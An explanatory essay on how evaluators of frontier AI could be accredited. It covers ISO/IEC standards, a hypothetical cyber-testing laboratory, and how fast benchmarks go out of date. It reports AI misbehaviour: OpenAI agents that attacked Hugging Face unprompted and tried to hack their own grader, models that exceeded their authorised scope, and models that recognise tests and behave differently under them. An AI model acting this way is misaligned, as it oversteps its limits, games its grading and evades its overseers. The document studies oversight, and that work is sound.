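# Accrediting the evaluators of frontier AI when test methods change faster than standards

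## Who evaluates frontier AI, and who vouches for the evaluators

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them and test their own models for abilities and tendencies that could cause severe harm. Outside organisations also test these models. An evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, or examines its developer's safety practices.

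Members of the public can rarely repeat an evaluator's work. The model may not be on sale yet, the developer keeps its records confidential, and the test questions are often secret, in some cases because publishing them could help someone build a pathogen. Readers of an evaluator's report therefore need some other reason to think the evaluator competent. Older industries often provide one through accreditation, the formal recognition by an authoritative body that an organisation is competent and impartial in carrying out specified tasks.

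### What evaluators do

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Hacking is the clearest example. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a note that the British government's AI Security Institute wrote before February 2025, describes a test format taken from hacking contests. Staff prepare a target computer system with a hidden "flag", give the model software that lets it use tools and recover from errors, and score it on whether it retrieves the flag. Success is strong evidence that the model has the capability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because better supporting software or some extra training might have let the model succeed. Evaluators call this effort to bring out what a model can do "elicitation", and the institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could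 claim to draw out as much capability as a well-motivated attacker might.

In an alignment evaluation, the tester wants to know whether a model tends to act as its developers intend, including when it could deceive them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model:

- Training did not reward it for subverting its developers.
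- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, turn up no tendency to subvert them.
- It never tried to while the company was using it internally.
- Its reasoning would give such an attempt away.

Apollo, a research organisation specialising in deceptive model behaviour, is now checking those claims at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the pilot involves a team of six for four months, with access to training data, flagged behaviour and checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). Prompting a finished model would settle, at most, the claim about tests. Checking the others requires examining the history of how OpenAI trained and used the model.

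An audit checks whether a developer meets stated requirements, and the auditor may never send the model a prompt. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Before issuing a certificate, a certification firm checks that the company has the policies, assigned responsibilities and risk-assessment procedures that the standard lists, and that staff follow them. An auditor could also check a developer's own commitments. If a developer promises that a named officer will approve the test results before any new model goes into internal use, the auditor could compare the approval dates for a sample of the year's models with the dates on which employees first ran them.

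Some outside reviews that look like audits are closer to peer review of a scientific paper. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report by judging whether the company's argument about the dangers of automated AI research held up, rather than by checking the company against a list of requirements.

### Why the skills differ

These kinds of work go wrong in different ways, so skill at one is weak evidence of skill at another. The typical mistake in capability testing is to elicit too little from a model and report that it cannot do something it can. Avoiding this takes engineers who can draw out what a model can do and experts in the risk being tested. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies, gives the examples of a cybersecurity specialist for cyber risks and a biologist for biological ones. Some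 capability tests also need social science skills. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and how well they do it with existing tools such as internet search, so they have to recruit, motivate and monitor participants.

The characteristic mistake in alignment evaluation is to assume that a model that behaves well during a test will behave well in general. Models can notice when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce found a related problem by giving models the same tasks and varying only who they believed they were talking to. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when they took the person for an employee of an AI lab. Older models sometimes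 revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, and Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve the problem. An evaluator who can design clever prompts but cannot read training records or monitoring logs has few other ways to investigate it.

Compliance auditors fail when they accept a client's account of itself, so their work consists of sampling, interviewing, tracing records to their source and noticing which records are missing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attacks, that assurance professionals understand governance and internal controls, and that neither background qualifies anyone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so the call for higher standards is partly a sales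 pitch. The admission that assurance experience is not enough goes against the firm's interest, which makes it more believable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, goes further and wants the audit team to include every role on the development team. Taken literally, that would mean most small evaluators could not fully audit a frontier company alone.

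### Who the evaluators are

Some evaluators are government institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models both before and after release and, as a state body, can draw on national-security expertise to design its tests. Nonprofits such as METR do much of the most closely watched work. Security firms bring experience of attacking computer systems. One of them, Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, tested the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5 before the model's release in 2025. Accounting and certification firms, such as Desai's firm Schellman, have long experience of checking organisations but less of testing models. Their work is starting to overlap with that of the technical testers. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now has a joint offering with a company named AIUC that combines a standard examination of a firm's security controls with quarterly technical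 testing of its AI agents.

Outside assessors do not always act as a check on the developer. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's results, assessments that test the same safety claims with independent methods, and assessments that only lend the developer expertise or staff. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz thought the Goodfire arrangement looked a lot like contract work, because the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers. According to the Forum, few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and their results are hard to compare because the field lacks technical standards.

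### The chain of trust

Trust in a safety claim depends on a chain of checks. A developer claims, for example, that it manages its risks properly, and an evaluator checks the claim. An accreditation body checks the evaluator and, if satisfied, grants it a scope, which lists the tasks and methods the accreditation covers. Someone must also check the accreditation body, and in the international system its peers do. A team from other accreditation bodies visits it, watches it assess a client, and compares its conduct with ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies.

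Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate was backed by a complete chain of accreditation. Schellman did the audit. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American accreditation body, had accredited Schellman for that kind of audit, and the board's foreign counterparts evaluate the board. A customer in Brazil who has never heard of Schellman therefore has some reason to take the certificate seriously. But that assurance extends only to the certificate's scope, which is Anthropic's management procedures. Nobody in the chain had to find out whether the company's models could break into a computer network.

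At the start of 2026, accreditation for evaluators of dangerous capabilities and alignment, and oversight of the accreditors, were still proposals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommended an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI, with tiers and specialist endorsements. It also recommended an "auditor of auditors" above the programme, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The government would give final approval to this body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A public authority would therefore have the final say, whereas in the international system accreditation bodies inspect one another. Without either arrangement, trust in an evaluator such as METR or Apollo rests mostly on its published work and its staff's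 reputation.

### Five terms that people confuse

Laws and press reports use several words for official approval, and they mean different things.

| Term | Who grants it, and to whom | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An accreditation body, to an evaluator, laboratory or certifier | The organisation is competent and impartial for the tasks in its scope | The ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman to audit AI management systems |
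| Certification | A third party, to a product, person or management system | The product, person or system meets stated requirements | Schellman certifies Anthropic's AI management system |
| Licensing | A public authority, to a person or firm | The holder may do something that the law otherwise forbids | An American state licenses a public accountant |
| Registration | The keeper of an official list, to those who file the required information | The holder is on the list; the keeper may not have examined anyone's competence | A lobbyist registers with the US Congress |
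| Designation | A government, to an organisation it has chosen | The organisation may carry out a particular official task | An EU member state designates a company to assess medical devices |

Certification, accreditation and designation can overlap in one organisation. A tester may have a personal certificate in penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) while her employer is accredited and also designated by a government for a particular job. The tester's certificate does not make the firm competent, and the firm's accreditation gives it no legal authority. Governments often make accreditation a condition of designation, which is one reason people confuse the two. The terminology adds to the confusion, since American firms that certify management systems have traditionally been called registrars.

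Certifying a frontier model as safe would be a much larger step than accrediting the organisation that tests it. The AI Security Institute said in an early note that the science of evaluation was "too nascent" to support confident assurances that a particular system is safe. An accreditation body can avoid that question because it only has to decide whether an evaluator does its stated tasks well, though this is also hard.

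### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors faster. The second was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, although nobody had asked them to, and tried to hack into the program grading them.

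Amodei's plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian states. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access close to that of the company's own risk staff. It would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. Amodei pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes sit alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to this step at once, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would be free to publish without the company's editorial control. Anthropic kept a right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that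 were merely unfavourable.

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. The proposal makes an evaluator's competence at one company matter to its rivals as well. If rival companies hold back because an evaluator has confirmed that the others are doing the same, an evaluator who misses something inside one company misleads all of them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic listed expertise and independence among the qualifications evaluators need, and it also decided who met them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed putting testing, auditing and embedded evaluators into legislation.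 American states had already begun to write outside audits into law.

In a White House accord of 29 September, companies pledged to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six of them have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, although the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work. Desai objects that the accord leaves open who qualifies. Brundage and colleagues use "auditing" both for checking safety claims in general and for evaluation against standards, so the word "auditor" does little to narrow the choice, and a company could keep its pledge by hiring either hackers or accountants.

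### A fixed standard for work that keeps changing

The obvious remedy is to write a standard describing what a competent evaluator does and accredit those who meet it. Assessors need such a standard to compare evaluators against. But it has to describe competent work in advance, and in this field the work keeps changing.

The job of evaluating frontier AI changed so much in about two years that someone who had mastered every technique on the AI Security Institute's early list could have been unprepared for METR's work in late 2026. The institute's early note listed automated question sets, agent tasks such as the flag exercise, probing by experts, and uplift studies. The institute hoped to test models at more points in their development, but its own testing came shortly before and after release. By September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external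 testing* (2026) was arguing that tests on the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Two months later, METR was preparing to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own monitors had missed. It had also just published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

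Vaguer wording does not solve this problem. A requirement to "use suitable methods" will never go out of date, but a weak evaluator can satisfy it on paper, and an assessor who does not know which methods are currently suitable cannot enforce it. Requiring evaluators to run a named set of hacking exercises is easy to enforce, but the results may mean little once models can solve all of them.

Some of an evaluator's skills stay current longer than others. The institute's early note recommends tuning a test on different tasks from those used to score the model, because reusing tasks inflates the score. That advice still holds, and an assessor who confirmed two years ago that an evaluator followed it could reasonably expect the same today. Skill at elicitation goes out of date faster. Success in getting the best performance out of 2024's models is much weaker evidence that an evaluator can do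 the same with a model released last month.

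## How an accreditation body assesses a testing organisation

A hypothetical laboratory with twelve staff offers AI developers a single service. A developer gives it access to a new model before release. The staff connect the model to ordinary hacking tools and tell it to steal a particular file from a copy of a company network that they have built. They run this test ten times on each of forty such networks and report how often the model succeeded. The laboratory now wants accreditation for this work.

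An organisation that tests frontier AI would go through the same accreditation procedure as a laboratory that tests concrete. Accreditation bodies follow ISO/IEC 17011, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2017) publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission. That standard covers only the accreditation body's own conduct. Other standards contain the requirements for applicants, which differ by kind of work.

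### Which standard applies

| Standard | Who has to meet it | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measuring how often a model breaks into a test network |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies, which examine an item or process and judge whether it meets requirements | Examining a data centre's protections against theft of a model |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | Schellman's audit of how Anthropic manages its AI work |
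| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes or services | Certifying that an AI agent meets a published specification |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Bodies that certify individual people | Certifying a penetration tester |

The imaginary laboratory counts successes under controlled conditions, so it would apply for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, 2026) reports that national measurement institutes work to the same standard.

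Laboratory accreditation would not cover some evaluations of frontier AI, such as METR's review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, which delivered a reasoned judgement. Inspection accreditation might, since inspectors also rely on professional judgement. *ISO/IEC 17020:2026*, a guide from the Australian accreditation body NATA, lists processes and work procedures among the things inspectors examine, and cybersecurity among the sectors they work in. An evaluator that both tested models and reviewed safety arguments might therefore need two accreditations, and readers of its report would have to check which one covered a given conclusion.

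### Application and scope

In its application the laboratory describes its legal status, staff and equipment, and proposes a scope. Under ISO/IEC 17011, a testing laboratory's scope has to name the products it tests, the characteristic it measures and the types of test it performs, with methods or equipment where appropriate. The imaginary laboratory might propose this:

- Products: language models that can use software tools.
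- Characteristic: the share of attempts in which a model, without human help, takes a named file from a simulated company network.
- Test: the laboratory's own set of forty networks, third edition, with ten attempts on each.

A reader could easily assume that this covers more than it does. It leaves out how much the model would help an inexperienced human attacker, whether the model would attack a network without instructions, and whether the developer's safeguards would stop a criminal from using it. The laboratory may not claim accreditation for any of those. A scope of "AI cybersecurity testing" would be easier to sell, but the assessor should refuse it, because nobody could tell later which tasks the accreditation body had examined. (A flexible scope would let the laboratory alter its methods within set limits.)

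The laboratory also signs an agreement that gives the accreditation body access to its staff, premises and records. If the laboratory works at a client's site, its contracts must require the client to let assessors observe the work there. An AI company with an unreleased model may be reluctant to admit another group of outsiders.

Before going further, the accreditation body must review whether it can do the assessment. The team it appoints must collectively know the specific scope and understand the work well enough to judge it reliably. Assessors are trained in interviewing, sampling records and writing up findings, but they often need help with the subject. ISO/IEC 17011 therefore allows for a technical expert, who works under an assessor's responsibility and does not need an assessor's training.

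An accreditation body can easily find an expert on concrete, but people who know how to get the best hacking performance out of a new frontier model are rarer, and many of them work for AI companies, government institutes or the laboratory's competitors. The laboratory sees the proposed experts' names in advance and can object to any of them if it gives reasons, which it will often have in such a small field. If no suitable expert is left, the accreditation body ought to decline the application for now, because an assessment without one would mostly check paperwork.

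### What the laboratory has to document

The assessment team reads the laboratory's documents before it visits, and the accreditation body can stop the process then if the documents are poor enough. The parts of ISO/IEC 17025 that matter most for this laboratory concern staff, methods, uncertainty and records.

**Staff.** The laboratory must write down what competence each role needs, authorise named people for particular tasks, such as modifying a method or analysing results, and keep monitoring them. ISO/IEC 17025 does not prescribe degrees or years of experience, so the laboratory sets its own criteria and the assessor judges whether they are adequate. "Five years of penetration testing" is easy to verify, but someone with that experience may still be unable to write the software a model needs to perform at its best. It would be more useful to authorise an engineer only after a model using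 her set-up has scored as well on practice networks as it does with the best set-up built by a colleague, which an assessor could check from the scores.

A laboratory that follows a published standard method only has to show that it can perform the method properly. A laboratory that invents its own method, as this one has, must also validate it by producing evidence that it is fit for its intended use. ISO/IEC 17025 lists several ways to do this, including varying the test conditions to see whether the results hold, and comparing results with those of another validated method or another laboratory. The imaginary laboratory could have human penetration testers attack the networks to show that each one is solvable and roughly how hard it is. It could also reword the instructions to see whether scores change, and search for shortcuts, such as a password left in a readable file.

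If the laboratory changes a validated method, it must determine the effect of the change and validate the method again if the change undermines the earlier evidence. That rule works well when the things being measured, such as concrete, stay much the same. A method for testing models can stop working even if the laboratory hasn't changed it, because a new model needs different tools or because its training data included descriptions of the test networks. The assessor therefore has to ask which models the laboratory used to validate the method.

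**Uncertainty.** ISO/IEC 17025 requires a testing laboratory to identify what contributes to the uncertainty of its results and to evaluate it, or at least to estimate it from theory and experience where a rigorous calculation is impossible. Part of this is ordinary statistics. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts on one network. If its true success rate were 26%, it would fail ten independent attempts in a row with probability

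$$(1-0.26)^{10} \approx 0.05,$$

so ten failures rule out, at the usual 95% level, only success rates above about 26%. A hundred failures would bring the limit down to about 3%. An attacker who can afford fifty attempts would care about the difference, and a laboratory that writes "the model cannot break into this network" after ten failures has overstated its result. Any assessor who knows some statistics can catch that.

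But the calculation takes the laboratory's tools and instructions as given. If the model would have succeeded half the time with better tools, the 26% limit is far too low as a measure of what it can do, and repeating the test with the same tools would never reveal the error. Weak elicitation also biases the result downwards. The laboratory can try several set-ups and report the spread, but it still has to estimate how much better a determined outsider might do. The technical expert must judge whether that estimate is reasonable.

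BIPM explains that traceability links a measurement made in a workplace to the International System of Units or another internationally accepted reference. An assessor who doubts the scales in a laboratory that measures physical quantities can therefore ask for the calibration certificate. A laboratory that tests AI for hacking ability has no agreed unit to which it could trace a score, so the assessor has to rely much more on the validation evidence and on people who can interpret it.

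**Records.** The laboratory's technical records must let someone identify what affected a result and repeat the test under conditions as close as possible to the original. Staff must record observations when they make them, with the date and the person responsible, and keep the earlier version of anything they amend. For a frontier AI test, the records would have to include the exact version of the model, the instructions, the tools, the limits on time and computing power, and a full transcript of every attempt. A developer may replace the model within months, after which nobody can repeat the test and the transcripts are the only evidence left.

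### Watching a test

The team interviews staff and watches them work, because documents show only what the laboratory intends to do. Accreditation bodies call this watching "witnessing". Under ISO/IEC 17011, the team must assess a sample of activities, locations and people that represents the scope, chosen with regard to risk, and the accreditation body must give a reason if it decides not to witness anything. It can also make unannounced visits or look at how the laboratory performed in comparisons with other laboratories.

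Suppose the assessor picks three of the forty networks and asks two engineers to run them, one senior and one recently hired. Without knowing much about hacking, she can check whether they restore each network to its original state between attempts, whether the model can reach the internet when it should not, and whether they log failures as carefully as successes. She can trace a 62% success rate in an old report back to the transcripts it came from. She can also ask each engineer separately what they do when a model refuses to carry out an attack. If one rewords the request and the other records a failure, their results are not comparable, and she can write that up as a finding.

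The assessor cannot judge other parts of the engineer's work. For example, a model under test may spend two hours scanning a network and then report that it found no way in. It may lack the skill, or it may have failed because a tool returned output it could not read, because it lost track of its earlier steps, or because it treated the request as criminal and stopped trying without saying so. The engineer has to work out the cause from a long transcript, and her conclusion determines whether the laboratory records a failure or fixes the tool and runs the attempt again. The assessor can confirm that the engineer reviewed the transcript, but only somebody who has read many such transcripts can tell whether she understood it.

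Successes need the same scrutiny, since the model may have obtained the file through a mistake in the network that no real company would make. Even the expert may be unable to tell whether the model recognised the test and held back. Steinhardt's remark that the field does not know how to solve that problem also applies to accreditation teams, so an assessor can reasonably demand only that the laboratory's reports acknowledge the uncertainty.

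The developer may refuse to let the assessor watch a test of its unreleased model. The laboratory could then demonstrate its method on a model that anyone can download. That would show whether the staff follow their procedures, but it would be weaker evidence that they can adapt to a model few outsiders have used, which is the hardest part of their job.

### Findings and the decision

At the end of the visit, the team meets the laboratory's staff, reports its findings and lists in writing any nonconformities, meaning requirements the laboratory does not meet. Suppose the team lists two: the engineers handled refusals differently, and the laboratory tuned its tools on the same forty networks it uses for scoring, which inflates the scores.

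The laboratory must then find the cause and extent of each problem and correct it within a set time. This may be expensive if the problem is extensive. For example, if the laboratory has been tuning on its scored networks for a year, it may need to correct a year of reports. The accreditation body reviews the response and can ask for proof that the correction works or send the assessment team back.

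Assessors can point out areas for improvement, but they are not allowed to recommend specific solutions. This rule helps prevent them from later having to assess their own advice. A laboratory in an established field can get the advice elsewhere, but in frontier AI testing the few people who know how to fix a problem may include the assessment team's technical expert, who is not allowed to explain the fix while on the team.

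The decision to accredit a laboratory is made by competent people at the accreditation body who did not take part in the assessment. They base it on the assessment team's report and the laboratory's response, and the body may not outsource the decision or make it subject to another organisation's approval. Separating assessment from decision protects the outcome from an assessor who has grown too friendly or too hostile. However, the deciders have not seen the laboratory's work and depend on the expert's written account of it, so a vague report gives them little basis for a decision.

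### Surveillance, suspension and withdrawal

Accreditation runs in cycles. ISO/IEC 17011 sets these outer limits:

| Event | Maximum interval |
|---|---|
| Full cycle, ending in a reassessment against all requirements | Five years |
| Assessment of a sample of the scope | Two years |
| Time between on-site assessments | Two years, unless the body justifies another technique, such as a remote assessment |

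If the imaginary laboratory gained accreditation in January 2027, the accreditation body could wait until January 2029 to assess it again, and the cycle could run until January 2032. The team would then examine only a sample of the scope, so in a laboratory with many methods, assessors might not examine a given method for years.

Many accreditation bodies are stricter. ANAB, the American board that accredited Schellman, assesses the offices of management-system certifiers and watches them conduct an audit at least once a year, according to its *MS Accreditation Manual* (2022). The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) works in four-year cycles, according to its *TPS 66 Implementation of IAF MD 17 Witnessing Activities*. The amount of witnessing can still be small. European Accreditation, the association of European accreditation bodies, was asked whether any minimum applies, given that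 some certifiers issue fewer than fifty certificates a year and others more than 1,500. Its *Question 45.8 ISO/IEC 17021-1* (2023) says that no written minimum exists for very small certifiers, but that the rules imply at least one witnessed audit per selected group of industries in each five-year cycle.

Between visits, the laboratory must report significant changes without delay, including changes in key staff and resources. In a team of twelve, the departure of the engineer who built the tools would surely count. The accreditation body can respond to a reported change or a complaint with an extraordinary assessment. The examples of significant changes in ISO/IEC 17011 mostly concern the organisation's own circumstances, but the last item covers anything else that may affect its ability to meet the requirements. An accreditation body could use that item to make laboratories report when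 their method fails on a new kind of model. It would have to state this requirement explicitly, because a laboratory is unlikely to report such a failure voluntarily.

Suspension places temporary restrictions on all or part of a scope. The accreditation body can also cancel part of the scope permanently or withdraw the accreditation, and it must start the withdrawal process if it finds evidence of fraud or of deliberately false or concealed information. It normally publishes suspensions and withdrawals with their dates. A wrong test result alone is not grounds for suspending, reducing or withdrawing accreditation. If the laboratory reported that a model could not break into its test networks and criminals then used the model to break into similar ones, the accreditation body would still have to identify a requirement that the laboratory had failed to meet.

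### ISO/IEC 42006 and the certifiers of AI management

ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO published in July 2025, applies to bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, as Schellman did for Anthropic, and not to testing laboratories like the imaginary one. The scope of such a certificate depends on the company's "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has chosen to manage its AI risks. In the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, ISO (2025) describes it as a set of additions to ISO/IEC 17021-1 that accreditation bodies can use to check certifiers' staff and procedures. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), a press release from the British certifier BSI, announced that the British and Dutch accreditation bodies had already accredited it for this work.

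India's accreditation body has turned the requirements into a form that certifiers fill in clause by clause. According to NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level;
- four years' full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work on AI systems;
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
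- recent experience of at least ten days of auditing or three audits of management systems;
- continuing professional development.

The audit team must also know the relevant law, the client's line of business, and how to assess risk, impact, data quality and bias. Together, its members must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. The certifier must not advise the client on AI management or carry out the client's internal audits.

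The certifier audits in two stages, first studying the design of the management system and then checking whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. Certificates last three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two years. In ISO's final draft, the length of an audit depends partly on how many people work on the AI system over its life, with adjustments for other factors. A small team with a dangerous model could therefore get a short audit unless the adjustments lengthened it.

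NABCB's form does not require a certifier to test a model or to be able to measure a dangerous capability. The nearest requirements are that auditors know AI methods and tools, and that the audit determine whether the management system is effective. If a developer's procedures called for a hacking test before every release, the auditor would check that the procedure existed, that staff ran the test each time and that the results reached the right manager. If the test were so weak that every model passed, a capable auditor might object that the system was not effective, but a certifier could meet every requirement on the form without employing anyone who would notice the weakness.

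A government or customer would be wrong to treat accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 as evidence that a firm can test frontier models. The standard is not meant for that purpose, and ISO is open about this limit. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products.

Two of its provisions would still be worth copying for laboratories that do. Before an audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit adequately without the material, it must tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead until access is arranged. A similar rule would give the imaginary laboratory a reason to turn down a developer that offered two days with a restricted version of its model.

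ISO/IEC 42006 also makes allowance for a shortage of experienced auditors. A lead auditor needs experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, which almost nobody had done when the standard was new. For up to two years after the year of publication, three audits of information security management count instead. Accreditors of cyberattack testing could likewise begin with experienced penetration testers, who would know whether a simulated network was realistic. Many of them, however, would have little experience of getting a model to perform at its best.

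The Japanese Standards Association (JSA, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 42007 is in development as a basis for schemes that certify AI products and management systems together, because AI systems keep changing after a one-off check.

### Who checks the accreditation body

Accreditation bodies evaluate one another for particular kinds of work. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2024) described an arrangement in which every signatory had to meet ISO/IEC 17011, and any further recognition depended on the activity. A body might be recognised for accrediting certifiers of management systems but not certifiers of products.

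Until 2026, one global organisation, the IAF, dealt with the accreditation of certifiers, and another, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), dealt with laboratories and inspection bodies. They agreed to merge in October 2019 and legally founded their successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, five years later, according to the Spanish accreditation body, ENAC. ENAC was one of the 156 accreditation bodies among the successor's first members. The new organisation took over on 1 January 2026. ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* describes it as the single international body responsible for managing recognition arrangements across all kinds of assessment.

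Below the global organisation are regional groups of accreditation bodies, such as European Accreditation and APAC, the Asia Pacific group that published *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC*. A regional group needs formal recognition from the global organisation for other regions to accept its members' accreditations, as IAAC's *International Recognition* explains for the Americas. If the imaginary laboratory were accredited in Britain, a regulator in Japan would have grounds to trust it within the limits of UKAS's recognition for testing laboratories.

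Those grounds are fairly general. Peer evaluators who visit UKAS might watch it assess a laboratory that tests drinking water. They could ask to see the file on the AI laboratory and check how UKAS chose its technical expert and what the expert wrote. But they could not tell whether those judgements were right unless they brought their own expert.

Accreditation bodies pool their knowledge of AI. The AIQI Consortium's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course*, which UKAS hosts, drew on advice from accreditation bodies in the Netherlands, Australia and Israel. But the course is about certifying AI management systems, so an assessor who had completed it would still need help to judge the imaginary laboratory's transcripts.

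## How quickly evaluation methods and standards go out of date

The imaginary laboratory could gain accreditation in January 2027 and keep it until January 2032, with only partial checks in between. By then, the accreditation's usefulness to a reader would depend on which kind of competence the assessors had confirmed. The table lists four kinds, roughly from shortest-lived to longest-lived.

| What an accreditation might attest | Example from the imaginary laboratory | How it goes out of date |
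|---|---|---|
| Particular test sets | The forty simulated company networks | Models solve all of them, or train on similar ones |
| Techniques of elicitation and grading | The software that connects a model to hacking tools | New models perform best with different software and settings |
| Assumptions about validity | A model that fails in the laboratory would also fail for a criminal | Models recognise tests, or behave differently with different users |
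| General skills | Calculating uncertainty, keeping the model off the internet, writing an honest report | Slowly, if at all |

### Test sets

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games. A model gets no instructions and has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. The test does not measure dangerous capabilities, but there are unusually good records of when it went out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game and that frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026.

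By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score, but on only one of two setups. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both November scores, and the dates below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

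| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best frontier models | Under 1% | – |
| 9 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation's earlier puzzle sets lasted longer than ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-1 remained a useful test from 2019 to 2024. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 89% on it in June 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 reached the ceiling on the adapted setup in less than six months, and the foundation is already working on a successor.

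Keeping test questions secret does not fully prevent models from learning a benchmark during training. The ARC Prize Foundation scores models on private puzzles, yet it believes that frontier models learned ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 during training anyway, whether or not their developers intended it. As evidence, it points to a reasoning record from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. Even without the private puzzles, a developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles like the public ones, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then train on the reasoning.

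The imaginary laboratory's networks would face the same risk if developers trained models on thousands of automatically generated networks like them. A high score would then show real skill at attacking that kind of network, but would be weaker evidence of skill at attacking other kinds.

Models can also reach the maximum score on hacking tests. The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench and that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize's table dates those two models eight weeks apart. On ExploitGym, another such test, the score rose only from 30.3% to 42.4%. An evaluator who had used both tests could still measure the next model's improvement with ExploitGym, while one who relied on ExploitBench would know only that the model's ability was at or above the top of the scale.

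A new test can reach the end of its scale with the next model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The score of zero could mean that the new model is better behaved, or that it recognised a situation much like a famous incident.

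### Elicitation and grading

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor results largely to the testing software. The standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings that it already used in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise long histories, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

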